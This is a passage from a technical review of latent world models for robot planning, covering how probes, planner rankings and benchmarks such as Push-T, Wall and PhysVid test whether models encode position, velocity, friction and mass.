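Terver and colleagues saw a similar failure when a robot arm had to pick up an object. The decoded rollout showed a successful grasp, but in the simulator the arm reached the target without the object. They also found a bug in the loss used to train the public V-JEPA 2-AC checkpoint. The checkpoint's decoded images looked much like those of the corrected versions, but its planned actions were much further from the recorded robot actions than theirs were.

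Slot-MPC's planner starts from actions suggested by a policy that imitates expert demonstrations, while DINO-WM searches without one, so the table does not show that Slot-MPC has learned more physics. The policy alone succeeds in 64, 52, 36 and 18 percent of episodes on the four tasks. Planning with the world model adds no successes on the first two tasks, and only three and two out of 50 episodes on the others. Without the policy, Slot-MPC fails every episode of Stack and Square.

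Small objects can also have too little effect on the planner's cost. When Spieler and colleagues had the planner compare the objects' masks instead of their slots, the background and large objects dominated the comparison. Success fell from 42 to 30 percent on Stack and from 22 to 10 percent on Square.

### Readable states and the ranking of plans

Probing the latent state avoids the decoder, but an accurate readout does not guarantee good plans. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM and several variants on Push-T for one pass through the data. One variant was also trained to predict the action from two successive latent states. Another, DA-LeWM, added a second task, predicting a demonstrator's action from the current state and the goal. A third had both tasks plus two that predict stand-ins for reward and value. The planner does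 not use the outputs of these extra tasks, so the tasks can affect planning only by changing the latent space and the predictor.

| Model | State probe (R²) | Action probe (R²) | Rank agreement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 49% |
| LeWM + action task | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 64% |
| LeWM + all four tasks | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 71% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 93% |

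The probe scores differ by at most about 0.03, while success rates range from 49 to 93 percent. The probes can recover the positions of the pusher and the block from all four models, but CEM needs a shorter latent distance to the goal to correspond to a better real outcome. To measure this, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random action sequences for each of 30 pairs of start and goal and executed them in the simulator. The rank agreement in the table is the correlation between ranking the sequences by latent distance and ranking them by real distance. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

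They also derived a condition under which the ranking must be right. Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between s_min and s_max, and the last state of a rollout is off by at most ε. A plan that really ends at distance c₁ from the goal is certain to get a lower cost than one that ends at c₂ if

s_min · c₂ > s_max · c₁ + 2ε

With factors of 1 and 1.5 and an ε of 1 cm, a plan that ends 4 cm from the goal is guaranteed to rank above another plan only if the other ends more than 8 cm from it. As CEM narrows its search, the remaining candidates become too similar for this guarantee to apply. For DA-LeWM, the agreement fell from 0.54 among the first random candidates to about zero among the last ones. A predictor that ignores mass has a large ε for the heavy box, but an encoder that distorts distances can make the ranking just as inaccurate, so we can't tell from a low success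 rate which of the two is the cause.

The differences in success shrink with more training. After ten epochs, DA-LeWM succeeds in 98.7 percent of Push-T episodes, compared with a published 96 percent for LeWM. Wang and colleagues trained each variant only once. Rank agreement can't fully explain the differences, because DA-LeWM and the variant with only the action task have nearly the same agreement but differ by 29 percentage points in success.

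A similar change to training raised success on Wall from 52.8 to 83.6 percent. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, trained LeWM on longer rollouts and on judging which states are reachable within a given number of steps. A point just behind the wall can be close to the goal in latent distance but far from it by the route through the door. The new training gave the model a better measure of progress through the rooms without teaching it any new physical property.

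### What search and replanning add

The success rate also depends on how widely the planner searches and how often it corrects itself. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated these effects by executing the plans that a planner considers, including those it rejects. They used released checkpoints of DINO-WM and of JEPA-WM, the improved model that Terver and colleagues built, with 144 episodes for each task. In every episode they executed all 64 candidates from CEM's last round in the simulator, each from the same starting state, and computed the normalised regret:

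NR = Σ(J_chosen − J_best) / Σ(J_average − J_best)

J is the real distance from the goal, J_chosen is that distance for the candidate with the lowest latent cost, and the sums run over episodes. NR is 0 for a planner that always picks the best candidate and 1 for one that picks at random. JEPA-WM and DINO-WM both scored about 0.6 on PointMaze, where the planner steers a ball through a maze, and on Push-T. On Wall, JEPA-WM scored 0.38 and DINO-WM 0.50. On a task in which a robot arm reaches past a wall, JEPA-WM scored 0.94, hardly better than chance.

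Zhang and Li then replaced each predicted final state with the encoding of the image that the actions produced, which is what a perfect predictor would output. JEPA-WM's regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, so the predictor was the main weakness there. On Push-T, regret fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Even perfectly predicting the block's motion would hardly have improved the choice among these candidates, because the latent distance ranks them poorly.

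Planning succeeded despite this. With a small search of five rounds, JEPA-WM's last PointMaze candidates included a successful one in 90 percent of episodes, but the lowest-cost one succeeded in only 56 percent. With the full search of 30 rounds, the lowest-cost candidate succeeded in 76 percent of episodes and a random one from the last round in 77 percent. The latent cost was still useful, since it guided the 30 rounds that produced these candidates. On Push-T, the wider search raised the success of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 percent with the same model. Replanning during the episode raised success on PointMaze from 77 to 91 percent.

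Replanning can also hide a planner's failure to account for mass. Suppose a planner treats every box as the light one and has to move the heavy box 17 cm. Each push covers only a quarter of the remaining distance, but after five pushes the box is about 4 cm from the target, which would count as a success on a benchmark with a 5 cm tolerance. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because a planner that treats the light box as heavy sends it 68 cm instead of 17 cm.

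### What the benchmark tasks require

In PointMaze and Wall, success means the final position is close enough to the goal. Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, must bring both joint angles within 0.05 radians of their targets. Push-T requires the pusher and the block to be near their target positions and the block's angle to be within 20 degrees of its target. A goal image shows all of these quantities, and none of the tests checks the final speed.

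To pass these benchmarks, a model has to represent the layout of the scene and predict how actions change it. On Wall, an action displaces the agent directly, so mass and friction have no effect. Push-T is harder because the model has to predict how the block shifts and turns when the pusher touches it. In PointMaze, actions are forces on a ball with inertia, so the model needs the ball's velocity. But the physics stays the same from episode to episode.

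The design choices that mattered most in Terver and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Models that saw two frames did much better than models that saw one, because two frames reveal velocity. Training with three frames of context worked best in simulation, while five worked best on DROID, a dataset of real robot recordings, perhaps because real arms and objects move in more complicated ways. Adding the robot's own position readings also helped, since many failed arm episodes ended with the arm oscillating around its target.

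Predictors built on DINO image encoders beat those built on V-JEPA video encoders, and Terver and colleagues suggest that the DINO features locate objects more precisely. This comparison does not measure how useful motion features are, because each input to the video encoders was one frame shown twice and so contained no motion.

The choice of planner could matter more than the choice of model, and changing the planner doesn't change the physics a model encodes. DINO-WM succeeded in 64 percent of Wall episodes with CEM. The same model succeeded in 0.1 percent with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single plan to improve its score, because the plans got stuck at the wall or the edges of the image. On a robot-arm reaching task, gradient descent succeeded more often than CEM, at 62 percent against 45.

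Success on these tasks is still evidence that a model has learned useful dynamics. On Push-T, LeWM succeeds in 96 percent of episodes and random actions in 2 percent. When Wang and colleagues trained LeWM for one epoch without SIGReg, its latent states collapsed and its success on Push-T was only 2 percent, which shows that the planner depends on the model's predictions. Terver and colleagues found that success tended to be higher at points in training where prediction error was lower. The rank correlation averaged up to 0.86 on Push-T and 0.47 on a set of robot-arm tasks, although part of it may reflect that both measures improve during training. The evidence is weaker on tasks where random actions often succeed. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, random actions succeed in 48 percent of episodes and LeWM in 74 percent.

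But all this evidence comes from tasks with one fixed set of masses and friction coefficients. In such tasks, a model with the correct mass built into its weights can succeed as often as one that estimates the mass from the block's motion. Success rates can distinguish the two models only if the mass changes between episodes, the images don't reveal it, and the robot has too few attempts to make up for a bad first push.

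## Probing planning models for position and velocity

A probe tests what a latent state contains without using a decoder or a planner. Researchers run a trained world model on recorded episodes and save its latent states with the true positions and velocities from the simulator. They train the probe to predict the true values from the saved states and test it on new episodes.

### Fitting and testing a probe

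A linear probe estimates a quantity y as a weighted sum of the latent numbers,

ŷ = w · z + b

and fitting finds the weights w and the offset b that give the smallest squared error. For one of LeWM's latent states, that means 193 parameters. A nonlinear probe replaces the sum with a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If a latent state stores a pole's angle as a sine and a cosine, no weighted sum of the two gives the angle over a full turn, but an MLP can compute it.

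The probe must be tested on whole episodes that it did not see in training. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split by frame puts near-copies of the test frames into the training set. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frozen in a Frame* that they made this mistake in an early velocity probe, and that its R² of about 0.86 was entirely due to this leakage.

Controls show how much of a probe's score is due to the world model. One control shuffles the true values before fitting, which shows what a probe scores by chance. Another fits the same probe to an untrained encoder with random weights. Such an encoder can preserve much of its input, so a probe may recover a ball's position from it, and only the improvement over that score comes from training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried to predict velocity from the true positions alone. In Push-T this gave an R² of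 0.08 for the block, presumably because blocks in some places tend to move in particular directions. A probe could likewise predict mass from position if the heavy boxes in a dataset tend to stand near the edge of the table.

Probe results also depend on how much data the probe is trained on. *PhyLatent* (2026) reports that a probe on LeWM's latent states for the Cube task reached an R² of 0.27 when trained on 1 percent of the available data and 0.74 when trained on all of it.

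### What a score can prove

A high probe score on held-out episodes shows that the latent state contains the information, at least for data like the test data, but not that the predictor uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this with CartPole, a task in which a cart must swing a pole upright. They planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model and used the true state as the latent state, so any probe would score a perfect 1. When they added noise to the simulated dynamics, the probe scores stayed at 1 but the planner's reward fell.

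A low probe score doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the probe may be too simple. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear function, which loses no information, linear probes did badly but MLP probes still scored 1. The quantity may also be available to the predictor without being in any single latent state, as with velocity in LeWM.

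### The dispute over powerful probes

An MLP probe recovers more information than a linear probe, but a powerful enough probe can also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the latent state. For example, a large network could learn to calculate friction from three latent states that contain a box's positions, so its success would show only that the states contain those positions.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue for linear probes on frozen models for this reason. They mainly criticise fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole model on the quantity of interest. In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had been trained to predict orbits, and concluded that it had not internalised Newton's law of gravity. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 test sets with physical parameters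 outside the training range. A linear probe on the frozen model predicted the gravitational force with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned model and 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs.

They traced the damage to the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. After fine-tuning, speed and orbital radius were harder to read from the model's deeper layers, while mass was as easy to read as before. The force depends on the radius, so the fine-tuned model had lost information it needed for new orbits.

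Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on simulated supernovae, and all of them predicted the simulations poorly. A linear probe for internal energy had an average error of 140 percent and a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 percent and raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the quantity during fine-tuning.

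This is good evidence against using fine-tuning as a measurement, but the case against MLP probes is weaker. On the orbits, an MLP probe reached a correlation of 0.88, close to the linear probe's 0.91, and had a slightly lower percentage error. Linear probes are also biased against strongly nonlinear quantities and can miss them in a good model, because the bound that Internò and colleagues derived on the probe's error grows with the quantity's curvature.

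The two groups may also be measuring different things. Fine-tuning on a few examples tests whether a model uses Newton's law when it learns a new task. Probing a frozen model tests whether the force can be decoded from its representations, which could be possible even if the force doesn't affect what the model learns next.

### LeWM's probes

On Push-T, Maes and colleagues used linear and MLP probes to estimate three quantities from the latents of LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM. PLDM is an earlier JEPA that, like LeWM, trains its encoder and predictor together, but it needs seven loss terms. Each table cell gives the correlation between the probe's estimates and the true values, first for the linear probe and then for the MLP.

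| Quantity | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
| Block position | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Block angle | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.902 / 0.990 |

LeWM beats PLDM on every measure and comes close to DINO-WM, whose image encoder was trained on about 124 million images. All three models clearly represent where things are.

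Correlation is a lenient score because it ignores errors of scale and offset. For the pusher's position, the linear probes on DINO-WM and LeWM have almost the same correlation, but their mean squared errors are 1.89 for DINO-WM and 0.05 for LeWM. The other figures suggest that always guessing the average position would give an error of about 1. If so, DINO-WM's linear probe follows changes in the true position but estimates it less accurately than the average would. An MLP probe on DINO-WM has an error of only 0.003.

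On Cube, LeWM's latent states again give the positions of the cube and the gripper almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99. For the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, LeWM's correlations are only 0.12 and 0.21, while DINO-WM's are 0.83 and 0.92. No model has a correlation above about 0.3 for the cube's yaw, perhaps partly because a cube of one colour looks the same after a quarter turn.

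The gripper's yaw is visible, so LeWM's encoder discards something that the image contains. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture to also predict the robot's joint angles and gripper pose from the latent state. The correlation for yaw rose to 0.94 with a linear probe and 0.98 with an MLP. The encoder therefore had enough capacity to encode yaw, but the prediction loss alone had not led it to do so. Yan and colleagues also got only about 0.5 for yaw from DINOv2 features, well below the figures for DINO-WM, so these scores depend on details of the procedure.

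Models with more accurate probe results did not always plan better. In TwoRoom, where an agent has to pass through a door, a linear probe recovers the agent's position from LeWM with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation for DINO-WM is 0.824, but DINO-WM plans better. Maes and colleagues conclude that LeWM's weakness in TwoRoom lies in its dynamics or in the planning.

For Cube, the probed quantities are the positions and orientations of the cube and the gripper, the gripper's opening, and the angles and velocities of the arm's joints. None of the quantities probed in any of the tasks is a hidden physical property, and mass and friction did not vary in these tasks. Later work mostly probes the same quantities. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), for example, again probes the pusher's position and the block's position and angle on Push-T.

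Push-T is also a poor test of whether a model encodes friction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that the released environment sets damping to the maximum, which removes an object's velocity at every step. A block stops as soon as the pusher does, so there is no sliding motion from which a model could learn friction.

### Surprise tests

Maes and colleagues also tested whether impossible events raise LeWM's surprise, measured as the difference between the predicted future and the observed one. In TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube, they compared normal episodes with episodes in which an object suddenly changed colour or jumped to a random position. The jumps raised surprise significantly in all three environments. The colour changes had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

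PLDM and DINO-WM reacted to both physical and visual changes in TwoRoom and Push-T. On Cube, DINO-WM did not react significantly to either, and PLDM's reaction was weak and inconsistent. LeWM therefore separates physical from visual changes better than the other two, at least on these tasks.

But a model needs very little physics to pass. A predictor that always outputs the current latent state as its prediction of the next one would also have a large error when an object jumps across the table, provided the encoder represents position, and a small error when the colour changes, if the encoder ignores colour. The test shows that LeWM's latent states track position more than colour and that the model predicts continuous motion. A comparable test for mass would show a familiar heavy box sliding 17 cm after a push that should move it 4 cm. Every frame would look normal, and the box would move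 continuously.

### Velocity

A sharp image of a moving ball looks the same whichever way the ball is going, so LeWM's single-frame encoder cannot capture its velocity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove that if the image depends only on the positions q, the latent state is also a function of q alone, so no probe can extract more about velocity than can be inferred from q. *LeHami* (2026) confirms this on a pendulum, where probing LeWM's latent state for angular velocity gives an R² below zero.

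This casts doubt on one of the results for Cube. DINO-WM also encodes frames separately, but Maes and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between its MLP probe's predictions and the joint velocities. They credit the encoder's large-scale pretraining, but a single frame doesn't show velocity, however the encoder was trained. A scripted routine generated the Cube episodes, so a more likely explanation is that the arm's pose indicates which part of the routine it is in, and therefore how fast it usually moves.

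In principle, a probe should be able to recover velocity from several latent states together, but the results conflict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to three successive latent states from the released LeWM models, and the probes predicted velocity no better than chance in any of four environments. Yan and colleagues got a correlation of 0.44 for the gripper's velocity from two latent states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider estimated velocities fairly well with an MLP probe on three latent states.

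A model with excellent position readouts can still give poor velocity estimates, partly because subtracting one position from another amplifies the errors. A position probe with an R² of 0.95 has a typical error of √0.05, or 22 percent of the standard deviation of the positions. If the errors in two frames are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a typical error of about 32 percent of that standard deviation. If an object typically moves only 5 percent of the standard deviation between frames, the error is much larger than the movement, and a velocity estimate from the difference has an R² of only about 0.02.

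The predictor may still use velocity that no probe finds in a single latent state. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained small models of the same kind on a simulated pendulum. They constructed pairs of episodes with the same current frame but opposite velocities, and divided how far the model's two rollouts diverged by how far the two simulated pendulums did. This ratio is similar to forecast dependence, with velocity in place of mass. A model that received only the current frame scored 0. A model that received three frames scored 1.12, close to the ideal of 1, although the velocity probe on its individual latent states remained at chance. On CartPole, the three-frame model scored only 0.21.

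LeWM's released Push-T model scored 0.009 on this test, but that result is weak evidence of what LeWM could learn. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had to switch off the damping to run the test, and LeWM had trained only on blocks that stop moving when the pushing stops.

An encoder with memory avoids the problem. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) finds that a linear probe can recover hidden velocity from recurrent encoders, which update an internal memory with each frame. Two of its models scored equally on that probe, so the paper attributes the difference in their performance to their predictors.

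### High rewards and poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider combined probes with a test of the predictor. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple tasks: Pendulum, in which a motor swings a pole upright; CartPole; and Reacher, in which an arm must touch a small target. They chose tasks with three to six state variables because a model that fails on these is unlikely to succeed on harder ones. They trained each model four times on images and four times on the true positions and velocities.

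They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let s be the true state of the world, f(s, a) the next state after action a, r(s) the latent state that the model assigns to s, and f̂ the predictor. The first condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and action. Encoding the present and predicting forward must give the same result as waiting for the real outcome and encoding that. The other condition is that different true states must have different latent states. Without it, a collapsed model would count as faithful. If mass varied between episodes it would be part of s, so a faithful model would have to represent the light and the heavy box differently. In these tasks the masses are fixed, and s contains only positions, velocities and, in Reacher, the location of the target.

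To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC):

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

Here ẑ_H is the latent state that the model predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions, and z_H is the latent state it computes from the real observations at that time. A perfect model scores 100 percent at every H, and a model that always predicts the average latent state scores 0. LRC was computed on 1,000 episodes of mostly random actions.

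The probes for the second condition were MLPs, trained on 80 percent of the episodes and tested on the rest. Each probe's error is given as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values. Position errors were between 0 and 7 percent of the control's in most conditions. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22 percent, and were much higher for the models trained on images than for those trained on true states. Even 22 percent is far better than chance, so the models represent velocity, but less precisely than position.

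The rollouts differed more. This table gives LRC after 10 steps on CartPole. The last column is for models that also received the true velocity with each image during training and once at the start of each rollout.

| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Supplying velocity helped TD-MPC2 a great deal, which suggests that imprecise velocity was a main cause of its poor rollouts. But supplying velocity made DreamerV3 worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suspect this is because DreamerV3's recurrent network receives the velocity when it encodes observations but not when it predicts.

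A model's LRC often did not match its reward. A version of TD-MPC2 given one frame and the true velocity earned a reward of 865, nearly as much as the 878 it earned with the true state, even though its LRC fell to 5 percent after 30 steps. LeWM had by far the best rollouts from images but earned only 151, compared with 757 from the true state. Swinging the pole up takes much longer than the 30 steps over which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the rollouts, so good predictions over that span are not enough to plan the swing-up. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 also have policy and value networks that learn from reward, which may make up for a weak predictor.

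A low LRC should be interpreted with caution. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned mostly from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, while half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes, so some of LeWM's advantage may come from familiarity with that kind of data. Each model is also measured against its own latent states, and a model that encodes less has less to predict. LeWM with a single input frame encoded no usable velocity (its error was 130 percent of the control's), but its LRC after 10 steps was still 79 percent. In another test, which used the true simulator, small encoder errors sharply lowered the LRC while the planner still earned high rewards.

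Velocity is only part of the explanation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained LeWM on CartPole's true state after passing it through up to three layers of an invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information in the state, including velocity. LeWM still solved the task with one layer but failed with two, when its position error rose from about 0.5 to more than 1.5 percent of the control's. Dynamics are harder to learn when the input is a complicated function of the state, as images are.

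According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This fits the results for the versions trained on images, but LeWM trained on the true state looks like an exception, with an LRC of 99.9 percent after 30 steps and a reward of 757.

### A ball missing from the latent state

An encoder can also leave out something as basic as an object's position. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained a small LeWM on a world with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls. A red ball moves only when the agent acts on it, and the agent must bring it to a target without hitting the white one.

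Zhu and colleagues sampled pairs of images and compared the distance between their latent states with the distance each ball had moved between them. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red ball, which the agent controls. The representation had not collapsed, since latent distances varied widely, but those distances were unrelated to how far the red ball moved. Zhu and colleagues call this "physical representation laziness", meaning that the encoder captures only as much as is needed to lower the prediction loss. SIGReg does not penalize the result because the latent states are varied enough.

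A low distance correlation alone would be weak evidence that a model doesn't encode a quantity, because probes can recover quantities that have little effect on latent distances. On Cube, LeWM's distance correlation is only 0.02, yet probes recover the cube's position almost perfectly. In the two-ball world, however, the probe results are consistent with the distance correlation. Probes recover the white ball's position with a correlation above 0.99, but the red ball's with only 0.16 for the linear probe and 0.06 for the MLP.

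It is not obvious why the encoder leaves out the red ball. The predictor receives the action, so the red ball's motion should be predictable too. Encoding one predictable ball may be enough to keep both parts of the loss low, and the loss does not depend on which ball the task needs.

The remedy is an auxiliary head, a small network that has to predict the objects' positions from the latent state during training. Each object's bounding box is a list b of four numbers, its centre coordinates, width and height. For objects that look alike, a plain list of boxes would be ambiguous, because any order is as good as another. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the head predict sums over the objects,

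Σ cos(ω · b) and Σ sin(ω · b)

for nine different frequency vectors ω. The order of the objects doesn't affect a sum. Adding up the coordinates themselves would also achieve this, but balls at 2 and 6 would then be indistinguishable from balls at 3 and 5. With cosines, the two pairs give 0.54 and −0.71. Because the sums resemble a Fourier transform, Zhu and colleagues call the network a Fourier auxiliary head. Its error is added to the training loss for both the encoded and the predicted latent states, and they remove the head after training.

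The effect on planning was large. The planner had to bring the red ball within one pixel of the target in a fixed number of steps, without replanning.

| Balls besides the red one | Steps | LeWM | LeWM with auxiliary head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.7% | 81.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.9% | 67.2% |

With the head, both probes recover the red ball's position with a correlation above 0.99. This is weak evidence on its own, because the head trains the encoder on almost the same quantity. The planning results are independent evidence, because the planner never uses the head. The probes recover the white ball slightly less accurately than they do without the head, so representing the red ball slightly reduced the encoder's accuracy on the white one.

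On standard tasks, where LeWM already represents the important positions, the gains were small. Success rose from 91.2 to 95.2 percent on Push-T, from 84.8 to 89.6 on Reacher and from 66.4 to 70.0 on Cube. Each figure comes from about 250 trials, so chance could account for some of these differences. The head also needs the bounding boxes as labels. An object detector can supply those from ordinary video because position is visible, but it can't supply labels for mass.

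## Probing video encoders for friction and elasticity

V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM can plan only with the information their frozen encoders retain, as Assran and colleagues acknowledge for V-JEPA 2-AC. The probes on planning models covered positions, angles and velocities, but several groups have tested video encoders for friction, elasticity and mass.

V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video clip from the visible parts. The encoder divides the clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and outputs a feature vector, or token, for each block. Its attention layers combine information from all the blocks, so the tokens can in principle represent how quickly a sliding box slows down.

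### Bouncing, flowing and sliding

*Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models* (Zhan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces PhysVid, a dataset built around three properties that a single frame does not show: restitution (which the paper calls elasticity), the viscosity of a liquid, and friction. For each property, it has 10,000 simulated training videos, two simulated test sets of 1,000 videos, and 100 real videos. One test set resembles the training data, while the other has different camera positions, colours and, for balls and sliding objects, starting conditions.

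In the restitution videos, a ball drops and bounces, and its restitution is the square root of the ratio of bounce height to drop height. The real videos come from YouTube and show objects ranging from a tomato (0.44) to a tennis ball (0.98). In the viscosity videos, a column of liquid lands and spreads, and more viscous liquids spread more slowly. In the friction videos, an object slides to a stop on a level surface. Zhan and colleagues measured the real objects' friction coefficients by dragging them across each surface with a spring gauge.

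The encoders were compared with an "oracle", a procedure that measures a hand-picked visual cue. For friction, it converts the object's path to a view from above and fits a parabola, x = αt² + βt + c. The deceleration is 2|α|, so the friction coefficient is μ = 2|α|/g. The oracle tracks the ball's height for restitution and the puddle's area for viscosity.

The readout from V-JEPA 2 is more powerful than a linear probe. At each layer, a trained query vector q assigns a weight to every token rᵢ and forms the weighted average

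p = Σ softmax(q · rᵢ) rᵢ

so it can learn which places and moments matter. Small networks then combine the averages from all layers into one estimate. Zhan and colleagues used the same method on DynamiCrafter, a diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise step by step. They also asked three multimodal language models, which accept video frames along with text, and gave them worked examples or instructions for measuring the cue.

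In the absolute task, the model estimates a property from one video, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In the relative task, the model predicts which of two videos from the same viewpoint shows the higher value. The score is the AUC, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing.

| Property | Method | Correlation, familiar simulation | Correlation, changed simulation | Correlation, real video | AUC, real pairs |
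|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Oracle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Viscosity | Oracle | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
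| Friction | Oracle | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Both encoders come fairly close to the oracle on familiar simulated video but fall far behind it on real video. The oracle's scores show that the real videos still contain the information, so the loss must occur either in the features or in the readout, which was trained only on simulation.

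For friction, much of the drop in performance on real videos comes from the readout. Zhan and colleagues trained the readout further on real videos of other objects and surfaces, without changing the encoder. The correlation on the real test videos rose from 0.21 to 0.73 for V-JEPA 2 and from 0.25 to 0.80 for DynamiCrafter, so the features did contain information about friction. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the original readout relied on the grid on the simulated floor. It also had to extrapolate, because the friction coefficients stay below 0.2 in the simulation but reach 0.54 in the real recordings. The improved correlations are less certain than a test set of 100 videos would suggest, because the videos combine two objects with three surfaces and so have at most six different friction coefficients.

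Relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. V-JEPA 2 almost always identifies the bouncier of two real balls, but its estimates for single balls correlate only weakly with their true elasticity. The two videos in a pair share a viewpoint, so the readout can compare the motions without correcting for the camera. A planner usually needs the absolute value, because knowing that one table is slicker than another is not enough to determine how hard to push.

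Single estimates can also be far off. DynamiCrafter's estimate for one ball with a restitution of 0.89 was 0.42, which Zhan and colleagues call reasonably close. The real ball rises to 79 percent of its drop height, but one with a restitution of 0.42 would rise to only 18 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks pairs of real videos by friction very well but does little better than chance on simulated pairs. Zhan and colleagues think the language models recognise materials, such as a towel, instead of measuring the motion. This shortcut would fail on two boxes that look identical but differ in friction. All three language models tested have much stronger successors, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

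PhysVid does not cover mass, but *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) finds some information about it in V-JEPA 2's features. The paper trained small networks on these features to exchange messages about the masses of objects in real laboratory videos. The messages gave an object's weight class correctly 70 percent of the time (chance is 20 percent) but its material only 15 percent of the time (chance is 11 percent), so the networks did not simply recognise the material. Size may still have helped, since the larger of two wooden blocks is usually heavier.

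### Where motion becomes readable

Friction can be calculated from deceleration, so it matters whether the encoder represents acceleration. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. The test videos showed a simulated ball moving in a straight line at constant or changing speed.

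Linear probes could read the ball's speed and the size of its acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes that distinguish possible from impossible videos in IntPhys rose from near 50 percent accuracy to between 85 and 95 percent. Joseph and colleagues call this region the Physics Emergence Zone. When they stopped attention heads in the zone from comparing nearby patches and frames, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed.

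The information peaks in the middle layers and weakens toward the output. This may be a disadvantage for V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts the encoder's final output, whereas the PhysVid readout could use all layers.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports a probe that distinguished eight directions with 96 percent accuracy at layer 4 of 24, earlier than the transition that Joseph and colleagues would expect around layer 8. Choosing among eight directions is easier than measuring an angle, which may explain the difference.

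Joseph and colleagues argue that video encoders handle velocity differently from a physics engine, which stores it as a few numbers and uses the same numbers for every calculation. They found that acceleration can be decoded as early as velocity, so the encoder does not seem to calculate one from the other. Direction of motion occupies 40 to 50 dimensions. Shifting the features along a single probe direction left the decoded angle more than 80 degrees from its target, while shifting them along all the probe directions together brought the error below half a degree. The dimensions that carry direction of motion also overlap very little with those that distinguish possible from impossible videos.

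This is good evidence about the form of the representation, but it doesn't show that any physics is missing. A predictor with millions of parameters can read a quantity from 50 dimensions as well as from one. The lack of overlap is weaker evidence, because a model can detect that an object has vanished without encoding which way it was moving.

The early access to acceleration is encouraging for estimating friction, but the probes measured acceleration in pixels and frames. Converting it to metres per second squared requires knowing the camera's distance and angle. Both varied in PhysVid, which may be one reason friction was hard to estimate there. Joseph and colleagues did not test collisions or the inference of forces, which are needed to reveal mass.

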